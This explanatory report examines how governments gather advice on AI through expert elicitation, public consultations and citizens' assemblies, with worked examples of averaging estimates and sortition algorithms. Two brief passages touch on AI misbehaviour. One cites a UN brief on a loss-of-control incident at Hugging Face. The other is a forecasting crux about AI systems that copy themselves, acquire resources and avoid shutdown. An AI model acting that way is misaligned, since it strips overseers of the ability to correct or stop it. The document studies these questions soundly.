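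4. **Exchange of reasons.** A facilitator circulates the answers, often without names, or brings the experts together. One may know that grid operators can switch to manual control. Another may have misread the question.
5. **Revision.** The experts answer again in private. They don't have to agree, and someone with good reasons for an unusual estimate should keep it.
6. **Combination.** The organisers turn the estimates into one figure or a range.

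In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts repeatedly exchange answers and revise them until the answers settle. People sometimes move towards the group because they are tired of being the exception, so the settled answers can still be wrong.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose that after revision three experts put the chance at 1%, 5% and 20%. The simplest way to combine these is the arithmetic mean:

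(1% + 5% + 20%) ÷ 3 ≈ 8.7%

Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

- Convert each estimate to odds: 1/99 ≈ 0.0101, 5/95 ≈ 0.0526 and 20/80 = 0.25.
- Multiply them and take the cube root: 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 ≈ 0.000133, and its cube root is about 0.051.
- Convert back to a probability: 0.051 ÷ 1.051 ≈ 4.9%.

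If the government had decided to tolerate a risk of up to 5%, this risk would be too high by the first method and acceptable by the second, even though the experts' answers are the same.

The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three is right and the government has no idea which, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability, because each expert has a one-in-three chance of being right. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making imperfect estimates of the same thing and tend to be wrong by a multiple, such as double or half. It also handles new evidence better. If a test result doubles each expert's odds, the geometric mean of the odds also doubles, so the organisers get the same result whether they combine the estimates before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean, they would get 14.9% if the experts updated first and 16.0% if the organisers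 averaged first and then updated the average.

However, one very confident expert can greatly lower the geometric mean. If the lowest estimate were 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would fall from 4.9% to about 1.1%, while the arithmetic mean would only fall to 8.3%. The median, the middle estimate, would stay at 5%, but it would also stay there if the highest estimate rose from 20% to 90%. Some organisers first test the experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who did well.

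Anyone who publishes a combined figure should therefore name the method. They should also publish the spread of estimates, because three experts who all said 5% would produce almost the same geometric mean as these three.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry since June 2025. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title by forecasting accurately in tournaments about world politics. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

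The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these median answers, except in the last row, which shows the share of each group:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not given |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
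| Year by which AI has an even chance of doing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI will do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The experts' answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%. They thought AGI was 80% likely to come this century and, if it does, 50% likely to come by 2050 (80% × 50%). On the same condition, they put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. That range shows how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts differ from one another, which a government would need to know to judge whether they agree.

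The institute defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was whether more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same article uses a different standard, describing AI that beats the top human performance on most non-physical work.

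An earlier round shows how much a question's wording can matter. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, also objected that respondents could not choose "none of these". The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

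The institute does not describe panellists exchanging reasons or making a second estimate in the 2026 round. In that respect, the exercise is closer to a careful survey of expert opinion than to a full elicitation. Some of the disagreement may come from facts that only some panellists know.

### Who counts as an expert

The experts in that survey were more hopeful about AI than the public, and the superforecasters were more hopeful still. Knowledge may explain part of the difference, but people who dislike a technology are also less likely to make a career of it. Researchers who specialise in catastrophic risk may be less hopeful than the public, since many chose the subject because it worried them. A panel made up of either group would give a biased estimate even if every member were honest.

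Superforecasters are a partial remedy, because they have a record of accuracy and usually no career in AI to protect. But they earned that record mostly on political events, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in one study had underestimated AI's June 2025 scores on three benchmarks, the superforecasters most of all. In a separate study of epidemic risk, most of the experts expected AI to reach one critical level of ability only after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

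The 2026 panel may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. When the survey opened, the longest software task that AI could do with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. Experts expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours. Organisers should therefore date every estimate and repeat the important questions. When the institute asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040, nine months after the first time, experts and superforecasters both expected a larger impact than before.

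### Ties to developers

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for its developers, or used to. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, sits on the UN panel, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind were among 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Barral has more influence than a reviewer because she helps decide the panel's conclusions, though she is one of 40 members.

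Some critics would exclude experts with conflicts of interest. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that such conflicts must be eliminated from the EU's panel because nobody can manage them. The EU largely took this view. Its experts should be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests, according to the copy of the regulation on Springlex (2025). The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, prefers to judge each case separately. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* holds that a conflict may sometimes be acceptable or even desirable.

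A panel that excluded developers' staff altogether would lose knowledge that it can't easily get elsewhere, such as how companies monitor models that they use only internally. Those staff could give evidence as witnesses without helping to write the conclusions. In an elicitation, the organisers can also calculate the result with and without developers' staff, and a government should know how much the two results differ before relying on either. If the expert who said 1% in the example worked for a developer, leaving out that answer would raise the geometric figure from 4.9% to 10.3%.

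The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI to disclose conflicts of interest, both as candidates and after appointment. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no individual declarations in the panel's first report. They recommend publishing the declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and adding a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. Withdrawal rules matter because disclosure alone can leave the advice just as biased.

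Ahmed (September 2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ties to governments can matter too. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

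Ties through a shared funder are harder to notice. The 2026 Safety Report had more than 30 writers, including one each from GovAI, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, which all receive funding from Coefficient Giving. The list of contributors gives their employers but not who funds those employers.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI smoothed over its disagreements. They argue that disagreement is to be expected among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions, and that showing it is part of the panel's job. Bengio has said that scientists should separate what they know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The panel made a similar distinction in its September brief on the Hugging Face incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of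 Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separating what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether more discussion would narrow differences over AI risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The worried group, all of them specialists, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and debate, neither group had moved much towards the other.

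Participants also looked for "cruxes", near-term events that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. Much of the disagreement was about how the world works, such as how quickly AI could transform society and how much evidence is needed to believe an unprecedented event will happen.

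A different approach is to ask experts what they would conclude from particular test results before anyone has those results. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how several hypothetical scenarios would affect society. If two experts disagree about whether AI will soon automate AI research but agree on what would follow, testers know to work on the first question. If they also disagree about the consequences, better tests will not settle the dispute.

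When two groups' typical estimates are as far apart as 20% and 0.12%, a single combined figure can mislead. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%, but neither figure is close to either group's typical view. A government would learn more from seeing both estimates, with each group's reasons and the evidence that would change its mind.

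## Open calls for comment and meetings with interested groups

Anybody can reply to an open call for comment, whereas an expert panel includes only people who were invited. Governments also meet with interested groups, such as companies, charities and academics, and officials can ask participants to clarify what they mean. Both methods mainly attract people with a stake in the outcome.

### How an open call works

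Take again the ministry that wants new models tested before release.

1. The ministry publishes its proposal with a list of questions, such as how long the testers should have.
2. It sets a deadline. US federal agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for comments on a proposed rule.
3. People and organisations send in answers. Nobody selects them, so they are mostly people who heard about the call, care about the result and have time to write.
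4. Staff code the answers, which means labelling each passage by subject and position. If a developer warns that a three-week test would hold up an urgent security fix, the passage might get the labels "delay" and "security". Staff can then read everything on one subject together and count how often it came up.
5. The government publishes a response that sets out what people told it, what it will change, and ideally why it rejected the main objections.

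The count in the fourth step depends on how staff label the responses. If they file a demand for compulsory audits under "public trust" instead of "regulation", the summary will show less support for regulation than respondents expressed.

A single reply can improve a policy if it contains a fact that the ministry missed. After Chernobyl, one letter from a Cumbrian sheep farmer could have corrected the officials' advice. The number of people who reply and whether they are typical don't matter for finding such facts, but they matter a great deal when someone counts replies for and against.

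In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites equally. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million, and a college student who opposed the repeal had generated another 7.7 million with a computer program.

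Most organised campaigns are honest, and a charity's template letter may bring in people who would never have written on their own. But a thousand copies of a letter contain only one argument, and their number mainly reflects the size of the charity's mailing list. Staff can group identical letters and read one, although grouping is harder now that a language model can word each supporter's letter differently.

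Large companies can influence a consultation without many people writing in to support them. They can pay lawyers and policy staff to answer every question, suggest wording for the law and ask for a meeting afterwards, while a small charity may have one person covering all technology policy. A short deadline widens this gap. The Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that it also disadvantages small businesses and anyone with a full load of paid or domestic work.

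### Meetings in Britain and the US

Before the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023, the UK government arranged 24 events, some with partners such as the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. The government's summary of the exercise, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), says that hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations attended and that many more joined online question-and-answer sessions. Ministers met people from business, charities, research and the media. A panel of ordinary residents also met around the time of the summit, but it was not part of this programme.

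The government had set the summit's five objectives before the events began. Participants broadly agreed that the risks of frontier AI needed attention, but they also raised bias, job losses, deepfakes and fraud. The summary came out on 31 October, the day before the summit opened and after the government had published the programme. The events could therefore do little to change the agenda, though they could still influence what ministers said at Bletchley.

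The summary warns that a view it reports may come from a single participant, and that the organisers didn't try to find out whether people agreed. Acknowledging this is better than inventing a consensus, but when the summary reports support for the government's own approach to regulation, a reader can't tell how many participants expressed it.

The summary called for a shared assessment of the world's evidence on AI risk, which may have strengthened the case for the International AI Safety Report. But it also said the UK would be well placed to lead such work, which suggests that officials already had it in mind. The summary also promised that the new AI Safety Institute would look at social harms that participants had raised, including bias, but the government dropped bias from the institute's scope in February 2025.

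On 13 September 2024, leaders and staff of the US AI Safety Institute attended a much smaller meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, to prepare for the first gathering of the international network of institutes that November. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 participating organisations. They included Stanford University, the Mozilla Foundation, the National Fair Housing Alliance, and institutions from Senegal and South Africa, but no AI developer. The session followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The rule makes it easier for participants to criticise an institute that might later fund their work, but outsiders can't tell whose interests a recommendation serves.

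The participants' advice was more specific than anything in the British summary. They argued that safety depends on where people use a model as well as on the model itself, so testers should study both. They wanted the institute to cover harms that AI was already causing, to publish details of how a model reached a test result, and to let outsiders learn whether developers had changed their models in response to testing. They also suggested a system for reporting AI harms, with incentives for civil society groups to contribute, which would help those that can't afford to work unpaid.

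The published account contains no reply from the institute. At the November gathering, the network's members announced over $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, which the session had named as a priority. However, the institute's parent body had already published draft guidance on the subject in April, so the members may well have funded this research without the session. When the institute's focus moved towards innovation in 2025, it was no longer an audience for most of the session's other recommendations.

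### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way for companies that provide general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. The AI Office began the drafting process on 30 July 2024 with a written consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary meeting on 30 September. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts that participants discussed.

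The chairs published three drafts, in November, December and March, and took comments on each. Participants could therefore see whether a draft had changed after they objected, which neither the British nor the American meetings allowed. The two-week deadline for comments on the first draft was hard on small organisations. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

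Independent chairs, rather than officials or companies, controlled the wording, but participants didn't have equal access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, reported in April 2025 that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit questions in large online meetings and hope that enough people voted for them. There is a reasonable case for extra meetings with the providers, since they would have to apply the code and knew what was technically feasible. But civil society groups can't answer a company's claim about feasibility if they weren't at the meeting where the company made it.

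Rights groups protested when the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every provider had to assess to a list that providers only had to consider. The final code did not restore it to the compulsory list, which covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

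This consultation had the clearest effect of the four. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

On 26 September 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced a "30-day national sprint" to shape a new AI strategy. The public could respond from 1 to 31 October, while the members of an expert AI Strategy Task Force were to consult their own networks and prepare recommendations. The Logic reported that the government wanted a five-to-seven-page memo and that one member, Rae, was unhappy with the timeline.

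*Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a report by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), reprints all 26 consultation questions. Fourteen are about research, adopting AI, bringing it to market, and helping Canadian AI companies grow. Three are about safety and public trust, and three are about security. One question asks what would make Canada's AI companies "own the podium", a phrase from the country's Olympic programme. No question asks whether Canada should do without some uses of AI. Even the first question on safety asks how to build trust while addressing the risks, as though distrust were a fault in the public. Respondents could object in their own words, and many did, but they had to do so in answers to questions about something else.

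The Task Force had a similar slant. It grew from 26 members to 28. Eleven of the 28 worked for companies, including the AI developer Cohere and the Royal Bank of Canada, and seven were academics, mainly in computer science, engineering and business. The other ten included a union researcher, the head of the First Nations Technology Council and the head of a lobby group for Canadian technology firms. Only three of the original members worked on safety and trust. A fourth, a law student, joined after Black scholars complained that the Task Force had no Black members. Scassa told CKOM that the group was "skewed towards industry voices", and thought asking members to consult their networks sounded like insider networking.

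More than 160 organisations and individuals, including the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA), refused to take part in the consultation. Their open letter of October 2025, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, called it a "pseudo-consultation". The signatories wanted the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative Task Force and rewrite the questions. The boycott denied the government their endorsement, but it also meant that, apart from the letter, officials received fewer detailed criticisms from the people best able to write them.

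The objectors launched a rival "People's Consultation on AI" in January 2026. According to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026), the organisers suggested questions about how AI had affected people's lives but let them write about anything. They also supplied a guide for holding local discussions. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that they sent the results to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. Some submissions raised subjects missing from the official questions, such as the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association's request for compulsory human rights assessments of AI in the public sector. But the participants in the rival consultation were self-selected too, and it attracted people who already distrusted the government's plans.

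### Who answered the Canadian call

More than 11,300 people and organisations responded to the official call, a record for the ministry. They gave about 64,600 answers, so the average participant answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. The pollster Alex Kohut told CityNews that some people probably gave up on the long questionnaire, and that it favoured those who could fill it in as part of their jobs.

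The ministry's figures partly support this. Of the 1,860 participants who named a sector, 35% were in information technology or cybersecurity. Of the 3,132 who gave a location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. Most participants gave neither, so nobody can correct the imbalance as a pollster would, by giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, searched the answers for keywords because the ministry hadn't said how common each opinion was. In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, it reported that words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%, and concluded that Canadians were as concerned about the harms as they were excited about the benefits. Its data can't support that conclusion because the respondents were not a representative sample of Canadians,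 and a keyword search counts praise for an "ethical" company as a mention of harm. Polls are better evidence here. In a November 2025 poll by Kohut, 60% of respondents wanted the government to be sceptical of AI and protect people from harm, while 40% wanted it to support AI for the sake of the economy.

The ministry also accepted anonymous submissions. The MP Luc Thériault asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, how anyone could be sure the submissions came from real people and not from AI (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Solomon replied that the call had "generated genuine feedback", but didn't explain how the ministry knew. Another MP proposed obtaining the names of everyone who had taken part, according to Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026). Collecting names would make fraud easier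 to detect, but might deter people from criticising their employers.

### The reasons for speed

Solomon told the MPs that AI moves fast and that Canada must not fall behind. The prime minister, Mark Carney, had asked for the strategy two years early. Solomon said that sorting the submissions with the help of AI took eight days instead of eight months. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told CKOM that he liked the urgency because Canada was slow to adopt new technologies, although he too thought the Task Force leaned towards industry.

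The short deadline saved little time. The government had planned to finish the strategy in 2025 but launched it on 4 June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). It published its report on the consultation on 2 February, the day the objectors had wanted the call to close. If sorting the submissions took only eight days, the ministry could have granted the extension and still had more than three months to use the answers.

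### What the government reported and what it did

The ministry published the Task Force's 32 papers and the public's answers alongside its own summary, so critics could compare them. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) found that the summary toned down the experts' advice. Nearly all the experts thought people must trust AI before they will adopt it, but some wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. The summary presented trust as a shared goal and left out most of the disagreement over regulation. Geist, a law professor, used two chatbots to summarise the papers, so his comparison may also contain AI errors.

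Scassa noticed a different problem in how the summary presented the public's views. Its chapters mention demands for "meaningful regulation", strict liability laws and penalties for companies that break the rules, but its conclusion reports a "general consensus" on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification, independent audits and AI education. She called this a convenient consensus around where the government was probably heading anyway. The two criticisms are compatible, because the summary could obscure both the experts' disagreement about regulation and the strength of the public's demand for it. Scassa credited the ministry with promptly releasing the material that made both criticisms possible.

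In the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon writes that the strategy reflects the voices and concerns of those who took part. Several of its measures do resemble their requests:

- $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track new risks, do research and evaluate models transparently
- a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products
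- work on transparency, including watermarks for AI-generated content
- new privacy and online safety laws
- free basic training in AI for all Canadians

The government plans no law specifically about AI. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, thinks rejecting an EU-style AI Act was justifiable. He is more critical of the lack of clear transparency duties, because certification is voluntary and companies don't have to disclose which works they used to train their models. He adds that privacy and online safety laws don't cover some risks, such as automated decisions in hiring.

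Solomon complained at the start of the process that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation, and Geist found that view largely unchanged in the strategy. Solomon doesn't say in his message which proposals the government turned down, or why, so the 11,300 participants can't tell whether their answers changed anything. The ministers may have weighed the demands for regulation and rejected them for good reasons.

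## Citizens' assemblies and other panels chosen by lot

The organisers of a citizens' assembly invite residents at random, whereas the people who answered Canada's call for comment were self-selected. The organisers then select members who together reflect the population and give them time to learn about a question before they answer it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest assemblies bring together about 100 people for about 20 days. Citizens' councils are much smaller, often 15 people meeting for a day or two.

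### From the invitation to the vote

Organisers usually send between 10,000 and 30,000 invitations to people drawn at random. Most ignore them. Those who accept give details such as their age, education and where they live, and join a pool of volunteers. A second lottery picks the members from this pool, under quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group. Politicians and people with a professional interest in the subject can't be members.

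Members start by learning about the issue. If the question is what a developer should have to show before releasing a model, a tester from AISI could explain what the tests measure, a developer could describe the drawbacks of a delay, and a critic could point out what the tests miss. Members question these witnesses and can often ask for others.

Much of the discussion takes place in small groups, because many people won't speak in front of a hundred strangers. A neutral facilitator keeps the most talkative members from taking over, and organisers plan the seating so that members meet people unlike themselves. The groups report back to the full assembly, which drafts recommendations, revises them and votes. Kyi and colleagues say that assemblies often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75% of members support. A government that wants to know where people remain divided should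 also ask for the recommendations that got less support.

### The mathematics of the second lottery

Suppose the organisers send 30,000 invitations to fill 100 seats, and 4% of recipients accept. A simple draw from these 1,200 volunteers would give each an 8.3% chance of a seat.

The trouble is that some groups volunteer more than others. Say that 35% of the population have a degree, but 60% of the pool do (720 people). A simple draw would then seat about 60 graduates. A quota of 35 graduates and 65 non-graduates corrects this, but the volunteers no longer have equal chances:

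- a graduate's chance is 35 ÷ 720, or 4.9%
- a non-graduate's chance is 65 ÷ 480, or 13.5%

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that it is mathematically impossible to correct a skewed pool of volunteers and also give each of them exactly the same chance of selection. The unequal chances are less unfair than they look. About 10,500 of the 30,000 invitations went to graduates and 19,500 to non-graduates, and one in 300 of the people invited from each group gets a seat. The quota gives graduates who volunteer a lower chance of selection because a larger share of invited graduates volunteered.

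Organisers usually set quotas for several characteristics at once, and then the choice of algorithm matters as well. Suppose they add a quota of 50 women and 50 men. Both of the selection methods in this table meet all the quotas:

| Volunteers | Number in pool | Seats, method A | Chance, method A | Average seats, method B | Chance, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 450 | 0 | 0% | 21.9 | 4.9% |
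| Men with a degree | 270 | 35 | 13.0% | 13.1 | 4.9% |
| Women without a degree | 230 | 50 | 21.7% | 28.1 | 12.2% |
| Men without a degree | 250 | 15 | 6.0% | 36.9 | 14.8% |

Method A never selects women with degrees, although they are the largest group in the pool. Nobody would choose such a method on purpose, but an organiser working with six or seven characteristics could easily overlook an exclusion like this.

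Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that older selection algorithms could give some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. These algorithms chose members one at a time, each time picking at random from the people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. In one real case, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an equal chance would have been 6.4%, but the older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%.

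Flanigan and colleagues' replacement, LEXIMIN, raised the lowest chance in that case to 2.6%. It makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. It builds a list of valid panels in rounds. In each round it calculates the fairest way to divide the probability among the panels on the list, then adds the panel that would improve fairness most. When no new panel would help, it draws a panel from the list using those probabilities. LEXIMIN would follow Method B in the table, seating 22 women with degrees in seven draws out of eight and 21 in the other. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

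LEXIMIN does not limit the highest chances of selection, so a volunteer who guesses which characteristics are scarce can lie about having them and raise their own chance to as much as 100%, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains. An algorithm that only limits the highest chances often leaves many people with no chance of being chosen.

LEXIMIN also draws from a short list of panels, so two volunteers may almost always be selected together, or never. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose giving every valid panel the same probability. The result is the same as drawing 100 names from a hat repeatedly until a set meets the quotas, but their algorithm is faster. It worked for 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried. Equal probability is also easy to explain to politicians, which matters if a losing side is likely to call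 the draw rigged. However, volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN, though more equal than under the older algorithm.

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the US and Canada and found that young people, racial minorities, indigenous people, and those with the least education or less permanent housing dropped out more often. Organisers keep alternates ready, but have to choose them before they know who will drop out. The paper's method uses past dropout rates to choose them. If a panel has 15 members under 25 and 15 over 65, and the rates are 20% and 5%, organisers can expect to lose three of the younger members and perhaps one of the older ones, and choose alternates accordingly. In tests on data from real assemblies, this method kept panels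 more representative than the usual methods did, with fewer alternates.

### Why the reasons matter more than the percentages

A poll's margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people who are evenly split, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*), or 9.8 percentage points for 100 people. If 55 of an assembly's 100 members vote for compulsory testing, support among the population could be from about 45% to 65%, which is too wide a range to tell which side has a majority. The 281 people who took part in workshops on AI by Nesta, a British innovation charity, would give a margin of 5.8 points, nearly twice that of a poll of 1,000.

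These margins also understate the likely error, because the formula assumes that everyone invited takes part. In the example above, 96% declined. Quotas can make the members match the population in age and education, but not in every attitude that led them to accept.

Lopsided votes are more informative, and they are common. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of the policies that assemblies proposed had the support of more than 90% of members. Some of this agreement arises because members tend to soften a sentence until nearly everyone can accept it. A Belgian panel on AI endorsed all its messages almost unanimously, but members were voting on whether to put each message in the report, so they could have said yes out of courtesy to the people who had written it.

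By the end, the members also know more than the public does. Their vote is a guess at what the public would think if everyone went through the same process, and a government that quotes it as current public opinion is misusing it. The members' reasons can be useful even if they don't reflect current public opinion. If members reject a testing rule because small companies couldn't afford it, a minister can check this and perhaps exempt those companies, whether 55 members raised the point or five.

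### What the panels on AI discussed

Connected by Data brought together just 11 members of the public for the People's Panel on AI, held around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. They attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, and questioned speakers. The panel recommended an international body to govern AI, a central role for citizens in British decisions about it, better public information, and training for workers. It presented these recommendations on 3 November, the day after the summit closed, which was too late to influence what governments had agreed there.

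The People's Panel also had an outside evaluation, which is good practice because organisers are poor judges of whether members felt free to disagree with them. But no evaluator could tell from one group of 11 whether another 11 people would have made the same recommendations.

Belgium's panel was closer to a full assembly. The country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024, and its foreign ministry commissioned three firms to run a panel on how AI should develop in Europe. The Belgian Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024) describes how the organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and chose 60 people, who met over three weekends. The panel considered what risks and opportunities AI brings, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

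The members produced nine key messages, on subjects such as jobs, education, deepfakes, monopolies and AI's environmental footprint. They suggested a minimum age for certain AI applications and a label for AI-generated art that names the artists whose work it drew on. They also insisted that a human make the final decision in medicine and take responsibility in war.

Any effect on the law is hard to find. EU negotiators had finished their work on the AI Act before the panel's report appeared in May 2024. According to a summary published by Press Club, some gaps remained between the members' concerns and the Act, notably on deepfakes and the environment. Representatives of the Belgian government, the EU institutions, companies and civil society responded at a closing ceremony, but the members wanted more. They wrote that they had done their part and now expected decision-makers to do theirs.

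Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a different method, the deliberative poll. Participants answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. They don't have to agree on a text. In October 2023 the lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US took part online over a weekend. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its standing panels, which people join by choice, so they were not drawn by lot from the whole population.

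The participants considered 38 proposals, including some on whether chatbots should seem human or whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Majorities in all four countries found it acceptable for a chatbot to use past conversations if it told the user, and support was slightly higher if the user could also delete them.

Stanford and Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. In November 2025 Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined them for a third forum on AI, with 503 people in the US and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before finishing an action. Cohere's chief AI officer welcomed the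 results because they underlined the importance of work the company was already doing. This may well be sincere, but the effect of a consultation is clearer when a company changes its plans in response.

Some of the lab's work on AI is not for companies. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado. The poll was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. That year, the EPFL AI Center (2025), at a Swiss technical university, organised a four-day assembly on AI with the University of Geneva for French-speaking Switzerland.

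| Panel | Members and time | Convenor | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11, around the Bletchley summit | Connected by Data, a non-profit | AI governance, jobs and public information |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60, six days | Three firms, for the foreign ministry | Everyday uses and economic effects, with some discussion of defence |
| Stanford and Meta, 2023 | 1,545, one weekend | Stanford, with Meta | Chatbots' behaviour |
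| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 | Stanford, with six companies | Uses of AI agents |
| Colorado law, 2025 | 254 | Stanford | Algorithms in work, healthcare and housing |
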